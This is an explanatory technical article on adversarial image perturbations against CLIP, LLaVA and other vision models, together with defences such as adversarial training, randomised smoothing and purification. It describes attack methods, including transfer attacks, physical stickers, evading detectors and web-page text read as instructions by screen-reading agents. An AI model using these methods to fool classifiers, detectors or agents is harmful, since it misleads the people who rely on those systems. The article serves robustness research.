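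The best-known experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" turns adversarial images into training data. It slightly alters each photograph in a dataset until a network assigns it to a randomly chosen class, then labels the photograph with that class. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat", and nearly every label looks wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images can still classify ordinary photographs well. The visible dogs can't have taught it to recognise cats, so it must have learned from the changes, which therefore have something in common with real cat photographs.

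Later papers disagree about what these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them belong to things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which are small and therefore easy to alter. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some perturbations, which it calls "adversarial bugs", don't use such features and instead exploit blind spots in one network's particular weights.

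Two networks trained on similar images will probably learn some of the same fragile features, so a perturbation that exploits those features may mislead both. By contrast, retraining a network would remove a blind spot that depends on its particular weights.

### How a shared encoder passes on its weakness

A multimodal language model receives the image only through its vision encoder. If *E* is the encoder, *q* the question and *g* the rest of the system, the answer is

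$$\text{answer}=g\big(E(x),\,q\big)$$

An attacker can move *E*(*x* + δ) far from *E*(*x*) without knowing anything about *g*. If the encoder turns the altered crane image into vectors like those for a man on a lawn mower, then a captioning system, a search engine and a chat assistant that share the encoder all receive vectors for the wrong scene. Anyone can download the most popular encoders, so an attacker may have full access to this part of a product even if the rest is secret.

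Malik and colleagues measured how far the perturbation moved the vectors that reach LLaVA's language model. The cosine similarity between an image's vectors before and after the attack averaged only 0.53. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found more direct evidence of the encoder's role by replacing LLaVA's CLIP encoder with a version trained to resist perturbations. They left the language model unchanged, and average accuracy on attacked questions rose from 2.5% to 30.1%.

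A perturbation that works in one use may fail in another. An attacker who optimises for one question may find a change that affects only the answer to that question. In the tests on 3D models, such perturbations transferred poorly to other inputs. Developers who retrain the encoder for their own product, or add a second encoder, also change the model that the attacker has to fool.

### What undefended models lose

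Wang, Zhang and colleagues attacked the CLIP model ViT-L/14 on 11 classification datasets, using 1,000 images from each. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, its accuracy fell from an average of 76.4% to zero on every dataset, including STL-10, a ten-category set on which it normally scores 99.5%. Random guessing would score about 10% on STL-10, so the perturbations push the model towards another category rather than only hiding the object.

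They then attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses the same type of encoder. The table gives CIDEr scores for captions and accuracy in percent for questions. CIDEr measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people, and it can exceed 100.

| Test | Unaltered images | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 121.6 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Flickr30k captions | 83.2 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
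| VQAv2 (general questions) | 76.7 | 7.7 | 1.5 |
| OKVQA (questions that need outside knowledge) | 60.6 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| VizWiz (photographs taken by blind people) | 38.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| TextVQA (reading text in images) | 45.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Most of the damage occurs at the smaller budget. Targeted attacks also work. Malik and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce three chosen captions for each of 25 photographs, and succeeded close to 100% of the time. These figures are for attackers with full access to LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, so they are not failure rates for a current commercial assistant.

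An attacker can try to make a segmentation mask disappear by lowering the model's score for every pixel of the object. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Attack-SAM* and found that the first version of SAM was vulnerable when the attacker had full access to the model, but resisted to some degree when the perturbation came from another model. They could also make SAM produce a mask of their choice. These results may not apply to SAM 3, which has a different encoder, uses the same image features for every prompt and must also decide whether the named object is present.

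Errors in the encoder's output can also make a robot move incorrectly. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) studies OpenVLA, a robot control model that combines DINOv2 and SigLIP encoders. It cites a 2024 result in which an attack lowered OpenVLA's success rate on simulated tasks from over 95% to under 5%. The attack's perturbation budget was 16/255, eight times the budget that reduced CLIP's accuracy to zero.

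### Why a weak attack makes a model look strong

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget:

$$A_{\text{robust}}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

The term in bold is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so one harmful perturbation is enough to make an image count as a failure. Finding one proves that the model fails on that image, but an attack can miss harmful perturbations because it can't try them all. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can only lower it.

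Malik and colleagues attacked the same undefended LLaVA model in two ways. In the single attack, they changed images to move the model away from one correct answer or caption. In the ensemble attack, they used several correct answers, then attacked the surviving images again with more precise arithmetic.

| Test | Unaltered | Single attack, 4/255 | Single attack, 8/255 | Ensemble, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
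| COCO captions | 121.3 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| VQAv2 | 75.5 | 28.4 | 26.3 | 0 |
| OKVQA | 56.3 | 11.7 | 8.1 | 0 |
| TextVQA | 42.9 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 0 |

On VQAv2, the ensemble reduces accuracy to zero, while the single attack leaves it at 26.3% and so makes the model look more robust than it is. One reason for the gap is probably that many questions have more than one accepted answer. An attack that makes "sofa" improbable may leave the model with "couch", which still counts as correct.

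In the TextVQA row, accuracy is slightly higher at 8/255 than at 4/255. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so accuracy under the strongest possible attack can't rise with the budget. The attack must therefore have missed some perturbations that cause errors. Testers can look for the same warning sign in any published result. Accuracy that barely falls as the budget doubles, as on VQAv2, is also suspicious.

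Different teams can therefore report very different accuracy for almost the same model. At 4/255, LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2 was 28.4% under the single attack but 1.5% in the multi-stage tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues. The teams' samples and training also differed, but attack strength is the most likely reason for a gap this large.

To make results more comparable, many researchers use AutoAttack, a fixed suite of attacks that sets its own step sizes. An image counts as robust only if every attack in the suite fails on it. If one attack succeeds on 700 of 1,000 images, another succeeds on 650, and at least one of them succeeds on 800, the separate robust accuracies are 30% and 35%, but the combined figure is 20%. Some suites include an attack that doesn't use gradients, because a model can be vulnerable to small perturbations even when its gradients don't help an attacker find them. The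 robot study used one such attack, Square Attack, to check that its results were not specific to PGD.

A fixed suite can still miss a weakness in an unusual defence. *PDA* (2026) describes a defence that rephrases the question at random and splits it into smaller ones. A standard attack calculates its gradient for one version of the question, but the model then receives another. An adapted attack looks for a change that does harm on average over the random choices *r*:

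$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_r(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_r$ is the model with one particular random choice. Testers who skip this step may mistake a poorly designed attack for a good defence. Malik and colleagues found a related case when they repeated an earlier test of warnings in the prompt. The warnings had seemed to help against a single attack, but under the ensemble they only marginally improved an undefended model's results.

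### Ranking models by their gradients

Strong attacks take a lot of computation. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AutoAttack took about 5.4 hours to test one large classifier on 1,000 images. The paper proposes a shortcut called Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA), based on the hypothesis that a robust model is most sensitive along the visible structure of an image, such as the outline of a face, while a fragile model's sensitivity is scattered.

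SGA calculates the gradient once for each image, with the model's own answer as the target. It keeps mainly the signs of the gradient, smooths them, and marks where they change sharply. It marks edges in the image the same way, and its score measures how well the two maps overlap. Ten unlabelled photographs are enough, and ranking five multimodal language models took 104 seconds.

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested SGA by comparing its rankings with those of a PGD attack in four groups of models. They measured agreement as the share of model pairs that both methods put in the same order, which would be 50% by chance. Each group contains exactly one undefended model. The last column gives the agreement expected from a method that identified this model as the weakest and ordered the others at random.

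| Group | Models | Pairs | SGA with faces (%) | SGA with scenes (%) | Undefended model only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, limit on overall length | 13 | 78 | 96.9 | 95.8 | 58 |
| Classifiers, limit per value | 14 | 91 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 57 |
| CLIP-type models | 7 | 21 | 80.1 | 76.9 | 64 |
| Multimodal language models | 5 | 10 | 76.2 | 69.9 | 70 |

SGA's results are good for classifiers but weak for multimodal language models. The five multimodal models are all versions of LLaVA with different encoders, and SGA ranks them about as well as a method that could only identify the undefended one. The ranking that SGA tries to match is also doubtful for these models. The PGD attack at 8/255 left the undefended LLaVA with 57.6% accuracy on questions that all five models normally answer correctly, whereas the ensemble used by Malik and colleagues reduced a similar model to zero. The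 four defended models are within 6 points of each other, and with 686 questions, models next to each other in the ranking differ by little more than sampling error.

Wang, Luo and colleagues report that agreement would average 98% with the best settings for each batch of images. But SGA has 4,608 possible settings, and choosing the best one after seeing the answer would produce high agreement on ten pairs even if most settings were poor. In the CLIP group, the model that PGD had found most robust usually came fifth under SGA.

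SGA needs gradients, so outsiders can't use it on a closed commercial model. Its scores only rank similar models and don't measure how often any of them will fail. It was proposed as a first stage before full attacks, which seems reasonable for a developer with dozens of classifier versions to sort.

### From one model to another

An attacker who lacks access to a model's gradients can calculate a perturbation on a different model and hope that it transfers. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with two networks for classifying handwritten digits. The undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the digits altered to mislead it, compared with 40.9% of those altered to mislead the other network. The other network was larger and had been trained on adversarial images, which may have affected the result.

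Perturbations made for one model should transfer more easily to another if the two share an encoder or have similar training data. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues calculated perturbations on public CLIP-type models and reported success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, without access to those models' parameters. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16/255 of its range, which is enough to be visible in smooth areas such as sky. OpenAI has since replaced these models, and the same perturbations may not mislead the newer versions.

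A failed transfer attack, like any failed attack, is weak evidence of robustness because the attack itself may have been poor. For example, the attacker may have developed it on an unsuitable model.

### Prints, stickers and written labels

The attacks so far change an image file, but a change made in the physical world also has to survive printing, lighting, distance and the camera. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) printed altered photographs and photographed the prints with a phone, and an ImageNet classifier still got many of them wrong. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier mistook it for a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

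The stickers were visible, so this attack does not keep the change to each pixel small. It relies on people dismissing the stickers as graffiti. The classifier was a small network trained only on road signs, and it judged each frame separately. A vehicle that also uses maps and combines many frames might not make the same mistake. Neither study tested a vision foundation model.

Handwritten text can make CLIP misclassify an image, and adding it requires no calculation. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a paper label with the handwritten word "iPod" on a green apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty. This is understandable because words in a web image, such as the name on a package or a shop sign, often appear in its caption too, so reading them helps CLIP find the right caption during contrastive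 training.

As in other zero-shot tests, the result depends on the list of labels, and adding "an apple with a paper label" might improve it. A multimodal language model can report both the fruit and the writing, so the apple example alone isn't evidence that a current chat assistant would make the same error. The mistake can also happen without an attacker, for example when a shop reuses a printed carton for different goods. Testers can check for it by photographing the same object with no label, a correct label and a wrong one, and comparing the answers.

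## What adversarial training and other defences achieve

The main defence against adversarial perturbations is adversarial training, which means training a model on perturbed images so that its output stays stable under them. The developer tries to minimise the largest loss that an attacker could cause within the perturbation budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

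The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, as before. In the outer minimum, the developer looks for parameters θ that keep the loss low even after the most harmful change. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over all training images and their right answers *y*. Training alternates between the two problems. For each batch, it alters the images with a few PGD steps against the current model, then updates the parameters once on the results. Every batch needs new perturbations because the old ones lose their effect as the model changes.

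Training CLIP this way from the start would require a great deal of computation, so most developers take a finished CLIP encoder and train it a little further.

### TeCoA and FARE

TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which Mao, Geng and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses labelled images from ImageNet. CLIP's text encoder stays fixed and turns the 1,000 category names into vectors. If $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the zero-shot probability of the right category, the loss for one image is

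$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)$$

According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), ordinary adversarial training ruins CLIP's zero-shot ability because it breaks the match between images and texts. TeCoA therefore trains that match directly. The original TeCoA used a perturbation budget of only 1/255 and two attack steps. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that later comparisons use ten steps, which works better.

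Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed a method without labels or texts, called FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings). It keeps a copy of the original encoder $E_0$ and trains the new encoder $E_\theta$ to give a perturbed image the vector that the original gives the clean one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|E_\theta(x+\delta)-E_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

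The allowed changes include no change at all, so a low loss also means that the two encoders produce nearly the same vectors for clean images. A developer can therefore swap a FARE encoder into a system such as LLaVA without retraining the projector and language model, which were trained on the original encoder's vectors.

TeCoA doesn't have this property, because its loss depends only on the angles between vectors. If the new encoder doubled the length of every image vector, the loss would stay the same, but LLaVA's projector would receive numbers twice as large as those it learned to handle. TeCoA also trains the encoder only to separate ImageNet's categories, so it can distort the vectors of anything else.

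Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if a new vector lies at distance *d* from the original one, its similarity to any text changes by at most 2*d* divided by the original vector's length. The bound is weak for labels with similar scores. If a photograph matches "dog" better than "cat" by 0.04, the bound guarantees that "dog" stays ahead only if *d* is below 1% of the vector's length. The loss also compares one vector per image, while LLaVA receives one per patch, so tests are needed to show that the swap works.

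Later methods combine the two approaches. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes PMG-AFT, which adds a penalty to a task loss when predictions differ from the original model's. AdvFLYP trains on image-text pairs from the web and keeps its vectors and predictions close to the original model's.

Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning (DAFT), from Wang, Zhang and colleagues, adds a term to FARE's loss that pulls the perturbed image's vector towards its own caption and away from the most similar wrong caption in the batch.

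### Results at the same budget

The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B with different encoders. Each cell gives the score on unaltered images, then the score under a multi-stage attack at 4/255. All the defended encoders had adversarial training at 4/255. The upper half comes from Wang and colleagues, who swapped the encoders into an already trained LLaVA. The lower half comes from Malik and colleagues, who retrained LLaVA for each encoder.

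| LLaVA | Encoder | COCO captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2 (%) | OKVQA (%) | TextVQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder swapped in | Original CLIP | 121.6 → 4.1 | 76.7 → 1.5 | 60.6 → 0.1 | 45.3 → 0.0 |
| | TeCoA | 90.9 → 32.9 | 61.4 → 30.7 | 51.2 → 23.4 | 17.0 → 6.2 |
| | FARE | 107.8 → 45.2 | 67.6 → 33.0 | 55.9 → 26.0 | 26.4 → 9.4 |
| | DAFT | 105.3 → 48.1 | 66.7 → 34.5 | 55.8 → 27.9 | 25.2 → 8.7 |
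| Retrained | Original CLIP | 126.5 → 3.6 | 75.7 → 0.5 | 59.0 → 0.0 | 44.1 → 0.0 |
| | FARE | 117.3 → 35.1 | 66.6 → 28.9 | 54.2 → 19.1 | 33.4 → 9.7 |
| | AdvXL-H | 108.4 → 73.6 | 66.4 → 48.5 | 53.4 → 37.8 | 25.1 → 15.9 |
| | AdvXL-G | 110.4 → 76.6 | 68.0 → 49.3 | 54.9 → 39.6 | 24.3 → 14.5 |

Scores are comparable only within each half, as FARE's two different results show. With FARE or DAFT, LLaVA keeps about half its VQAv2 accuracy under attack.

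DAFT's advantage over FARE is small. A lead of 1.5 points on 1,000 questions could be due to chance, though DAFT matched or beat FARE on all six tests at 2/255. Wang and colleagues also tried the two parts of the loss separately. At 2/255, FARE's part alone averaged 29.0% on visual questions, the caption part alone averaged 24.2%, and the two together averaged 30.1%.

TeCoA's poor results come partly from the training data. Wang and colleagues trained every method on COCO, whose pictures usually show several objects and whose labels cover far fewer categories than ImageNet's. When Schlarmann and colleagues trained TeCoA and FARE on ImageNet at 4/255, the two were almost equally robust in zero-shot classification, averaging 31.9% and 32.4% accuracy under attacks of the same strength. FARE was clearly more accurate on clean images, at 61.1% compared with TeCoA's 54.2%.

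Even the small difference in robustness comes from one dataset, PCAM, which asks whether a tissue sample contains a tumour. FARE scores 50.0% on clean PCAM images and 50.2% under attack. Since there are only two possible answers, the model almost certainly gives nearly every image the same one, which an attacker can't change because it doesn't depend on the image. Without PCAM, the averages are 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA.

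### Adversarial training at web scale

Malik and colleagues say the AdvXL encoders do much better under attack because they were trained adversarially on a huge set of web images and captions before a final stage on ImageNet. They are also larger than CLIP's encoder, but size doesn't explain the whole advantage. AdvXLCLIP-L, which skips the ImageNet stage, is the same size as the CLIP encoder in LLaVA. Under the ensemble attack at 8/255, it scored 53.1 on COCO captions and 37.6% on VQAv2, compared with 17.9 and 19.1% for FARE. On clean COCO images it scored 120.3, close to ordinary CLIP's 121.3.

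Malik and colleagues argue that methods such as FARE can't become much more robust because they must stay close to CLIP's original vectors. But the AdvXL encoders also had far more adversarial training, which could explain their greater robustness. An encoder trained adversarially on ImageNet alone didn't have to imitate CLIP either, and it scored only 11.3 on COCO under the same attack. Its smaller size may have lowered that score, but freedom from CLIP's vectors is evidently not enough. Training with FARE's loss on the web images used for AdvXL would separate the two explanations.

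Adversarial training can also include the language model. Malik and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and trained the rest of LLaVA on perturbed images. With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, this raised average accuracy on visual questions under the 8/255 ensemble attack from 25.9% to 30.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 51.9% to 49.4%. With ordinary CLIP, clean accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5% and accuracy under attack stayed at zero.

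A likely reason is that a language model trained to give the right answer from the vectors of a different scene can only learn to rely less on the image. The result is therefore weak evidence about training an ordinary CLIP encoder and the language model together.

### What robustness costs

A robust model has to give up the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. These patterns help it classify ordinary images, so its performance on them drops, most of all on tasks that depend on fine detail. In the tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, FARE at 4/255 lowered LLaVA's score on unaltered images by 11% on COCO captions and by 26% on TextVQA, which requires reading text. Zero-shot accuracy on the satellite images of EuroSAT fell from 62.6% to 18.3%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. LLaVA's F1 score (a combined measure of false reports and misses) on POPE, the test for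 hallucinated objects, fell from 84.5 to 76.3.

Training with a smaller perturbation budget reduces these losses but also gives less protection. FARE trained at 2/255 averaged 67.0% in clean zero-shot classification, 6 points more than the version trained at 4/255. Under attack at 4/255, it averaged 20.5%, 12 points less than that version.

Adversarial training also takes more computation, about 11 times as much per batch as ordinary training when it uses ten attack steps and one update. Two passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million images therefore take as much computation as ordinary training on about 28 million images. This is only 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally, which took 32 passes through 400 million images. Adversarial training on all of CLIP's data with ten attack steps would take 11 times as much computation as the original training. The trained robust encoder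 runs as fast as the old one.

The protection also depends on the attack. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce six chosen captions for each of 25 photographs. They always succeeded with the original encoder and never with FARE or TeCoA at 4/255. But Malik and colleagues report that targeted attacks on FARE largely succeed again at 8/255. FARE gives good protection against perturbations made for a different encoder. Images that reduced ordinary LLaVA's caption score to 3.1 had almost no effect on LLaVA with FARE, which scored 105.3. However, an attacker can download the FARE encoder and calculate perturbations for it instead.

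Combining a robust encoder with an ordinary one removes most of the protection. Under a single attack at 4/255, LLaVA scored 93.2 on COCO captions with AdvXL-G alone and 18.1 with both AdvXL-G and CLIP. The attacker only needs to corrupt the vectors from CLIP, because the language model uses those as well.

### Robust encoders under natural variation

Adversarial training prepares a model for small changes to pixel values. Robustness to these changes is little evidence that the model can handle images of cluttered scenes or objects with misleading labels. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, April 2026) audited 22 models on such images, including six CLIP encoders with adversarial training (four FARE and two TeCoA). The tests covered classification, segmentation and visual question answering.

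There were three sets of images. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that an older network got wrong. RTA-100 has 1,000 photographs of objects with a wrong word attached, like the apple with the "iPod" label. The third set contains generated animal pictures. A search program kept changing the prompt, for example to "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day", until a classifier usually got the pictures wrong.

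The robust CLIP models did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases, including on ImageNet-A, where their accuracy was 34.2%, and RTA-100, where it was 31.6%. SigLIP 2, which had no adversarial training, did best overall.

Jia and colleagues conclude that adversarial fine-tuning can make a model more vulnerable to natural variation, and note that the robust models did about as well as ordinary CLIP on ImageNet. But ImageNet accuracy reflects only part of the damage, because developers usually train TeCoA and FARE on ImageNet photographs. On the 13 other datasets that Schlarmann and colleagues tested, FARE at 4/255 was 12 points less accurate than CLIP on clean images. The robust models may therefore do badly on unusual photographs only because they have become worse at recognising most things. Jia and colleagues also tested none of the AdvXL encoders, which lose less clean accuracy on several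 tasks.

Either way, a high robust accuracy at 4/255 is no evidence that a model will cope with unusual photographs.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee for classifiers, which no test with attacks can provide. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of an image, add random noise to each, classify them all and choose the most frequent answer. If this answer has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other answer has at most $p_B$, no perturbation with an overall length below

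$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the winner. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 99% becomes 2.33. The guarantee holds because a perturbation moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by a small distance. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the probability of each answer can change only a little.

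The method certifies that the answer stays the same, but that answer may be wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images for which the answer is both right and stable. Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet for a radius of 0.5. The method estimates the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of error, such as 0.1%.

The certified changes are very small for large images. With σ = 0.25, $p_A$ = 99% and $p_B$ = 1%, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 0.4 brightness levels per value. A budget of 2/255 allows a perturbation with a length of up to

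$$\frac{2}{255}\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 3.0$$

With 100,000 noisy copies, the largest radius that could be certified with 99.9% confidence is about 3.8σ, and only if every copy got the same answer. Covering 2/255 this way would require a σ of 0.8, or 204 brightness levels, and noise that strong would hide most of the picture. Each certificate would also take 100,000 runs of the model.

Open-ended answers are hard to certify because the method has to count votes. A chat assistant might describe 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph in 1,000 different ways, so no answer would have a majority. Developers could group descriptions with the same meaning, but the guarantee would then apply to the group and depend on the person or model that did the grouping. It is easier to certify a fixed question with few possible answers, such as whether the picture shows a weapon. The certificate still covers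 only changes to the image, so a differently worded question needs a new one.

### Purification and detection

Input purification is meant to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the model. Simple methods blur or compress the image. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), Nie, Guo and colleagues add noise and then have an image generator remove it, which should remove the perturbation too.

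Malik and colleagues found that adding noise alone made an ordinary LLaVA about as robust as some adversarially trained models, and barely lowered its clean scores. Noise raised the average similarity between perturbed and clean vectors from 0.53 to 0.71. For their own robust model, the similarity was already about 0.95, so noise could do little to improve it. The benefit remained when the attack averaged over many noisy versions of the image, but Malik and colleagues say it does not extend to an attacker with full access who adapts to the defence.

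Many earlier purifiers failed because they made gradients useless to standard attacks while harmful perturbations still existed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found this problem in seven. Its adapted attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. One technique applies the purifier as usual but calculates the gradient as if the purifier had left the image unchanged. This works because a good purifier changes the image very little.

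Detection leaves the image alone and tries to recognise that someone has altered it, so that the system can refuse to answer. An attacker who knows the detector can include its suspicion score *D* in the attack:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)-\lambda\,D(x+\delta)$$

The number λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten detectors they examined in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* with attacks of this kind. Those detectors protected small classifiers, but the same approach works against any detector whose gradient the attacker can calculate or estimate.

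False alarms are a problem even if the attacker doesn't adapt. Suppose one image in 10,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of ordinary images. Among a million images, it flags 95 of the 100 adversarial ones and 9,999 ordinary ones, so fewer than 1% of the images it flags are adversarial.

### Making the text encoder robust

TeCoA, FARE and DAFT change only the image encoder, but an attacker may be able to alter the text instead. For example, a seller could misspell a word in a product description so that a search for banned goods misses the listing. Jia and colleagues cite evidence that changes in wording, grammar and meaning can easily disrupt CLIP's text encoder.

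*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), by Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, applies FARE's idea to text. If *T*₀ is the original text encoder and *T* the new one, training minimises

$$\max_{t'\,:\,d(t,t')\le k}\;\big\|T(t')-T_0(t)\big\|_2^2$$

where *d* counts the characters that someone has to insert, delete or replace to turn the text *t* into *t*′. Letters can't change by a small fraction as pixel values can, so the attack has to try out different edits instead of following a gradient in small steps. The researchers report better zero-shot accuracy on altered texts, and better image search when they combined the new text encoder with a robust image encoder.

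This kind of training has to exclude edits that change the meaning. "Cat" and "car" differ by only one letter, and a text encoder that learned to ignore that letter would confuse the two. A robust text encoder also does not protect LLaVA, which uses only CLIP's image encoder.

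## What the weaknesses mean for deployment

Before deploying a vision model, a company needs to know how often the model will fail on the company's own images and how much harm each failure will do, and it can't learn either from a benchmark average.

The mix of images in deployment usually differs from the mix in the benchmark. Suppose 95% of a benchmark's photographs show daylight and 5% show night, and a model gets 95% of the daylight photographs and 60% of the night photographs right. Its benchmark accuracy is 93.25%. If half of a customer's photographs are taken at night, the model's accuracy there is 77.5%, and its error rate is more than three times as high.

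Errors also differ in cost. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 10 have a disease, and suppose that missing one sick patient does as much harm as 100 false alarms:

| | Sick patients missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Total harm, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 99 | 90.0% | 199 |
| Model B | 5 | 10 | 98.5% | 510 |

Model B has far higher accuracy and does more than twice the harm.

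Some people also gain from errors and will keep trying until they cause one. If a filter catches 95% of banned advertisements and a seller submits ten different versions, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming the attempts are independent.

### Four uses compared

| Use | Who controls the image | Who can check the output | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
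| Medical imaging | Hospital staff | A specialist, if one looks at every image | A missed disease, or needless tests and treatment |
| Driving | Nobody fully, though anyone can put a sticker on a sign | The driver or other sensors, within seconds | Possibly injury or death |
| Content moderation | The person who uploads it | Moderators, for a sample of cases and for appeals | Usually little per error, but some material does serious harm |
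| Software agents that read screens | Website owners, advertisers and people who send messages | The user, often only after the agent has acted | Nothing for a wrong click, a lot for a wrong payment |

Adversarial perturbations are a less pressing problem in hospitals than unfamiliar scanners and lost files, because few people have both a motive to alter a scan and the access to do it. They matter more in content moderation, where the person who gains from an error also chooses the image.

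Human review can catch fewer of a model's errors than it appears to. If a radiologist reads only the images that the model flags, nobody sees the ones it missed. Similarly, moderators hear from users who appeal when a filter removes their posts, but a seller whose banned advertisement got through won't report it.

Screen-reading agents act on images that outsiders can control, with little checking. A web page can contain text that the agent treats as an instruction, much as CLIP classified an apple labelled "iPod" as an iPod. Even without improving the model, the developer can limit the damage by having the agent ask the user before it pays for, deletes or sends anything.

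### When the image never arrives

An image can get lost between the user and the model. *Hearsay*, a study of medical diagnoses without an image, lists several ways this can happen in a clinic. A retrieval step may fail, the patient record may arrive without the scan, or a software agent may pass on only a description of the patient. Suppose a product handles 100,000 requests, 0.1% of them lose their image, and the model invents a description in 60% of those cases, roughly the rate that Asadi and colleagues measured. The result is

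$$100{,}000\times 0.001\times 0.6=60\ \text{invented reports}$$

They make up 0.06% of all requests, too few to noticeably change an average score, and each one reads like an ordinary report.

Invented medical reports also tend to be alarming. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image without supplying any image, 200 times for each kind. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal findings and refusals, and the common ones included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. *Hearsay* (2026) reports that the invented diagnoses vary with the demographic details in the text, so they could harm some groups of patients more than others.

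An ordinary program can prevent this failure by checking each request just before it goes to the model. A check at upload would miss any image that a later step dropped. The program confirms that the request contains the expected number of images, that each file opens, and that no image is blank. It also confirms that the identifier stored with each image matches the patient and examination in the request. If a check fails, the program returns an error instead of calling the model. In the example, it would stop all 100 incomplete requests, and the number of invented reports would fall from 60 to zero.

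The identifier matters because another patient's scan is a perfectly valid file. Without that comparison, the program would let it through.

As a further safeguard, Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing the model's answer with the one it gives without the image. They report that a companion study used this comparison, together with other cross-checks, to reduce invented descriptions to zero in a system for heart images. The method needs extra model runs for every request. Matching answers also don't always mean that the model ignored the image, since "normal" may be both the right answer and the model's usual guess.

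### How realistic are attacks?

Most people who want to fool a vision system have easier methods than calculating a perturbation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes attacks on ID.me, a service that verifies identity by face recognition. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes, or pictures and videos of other people. US prosecutors later said that a man in New Jersey had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

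The NIST report also cites a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, the fake websites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages on which the detector was uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used the optimisation methods common in research.

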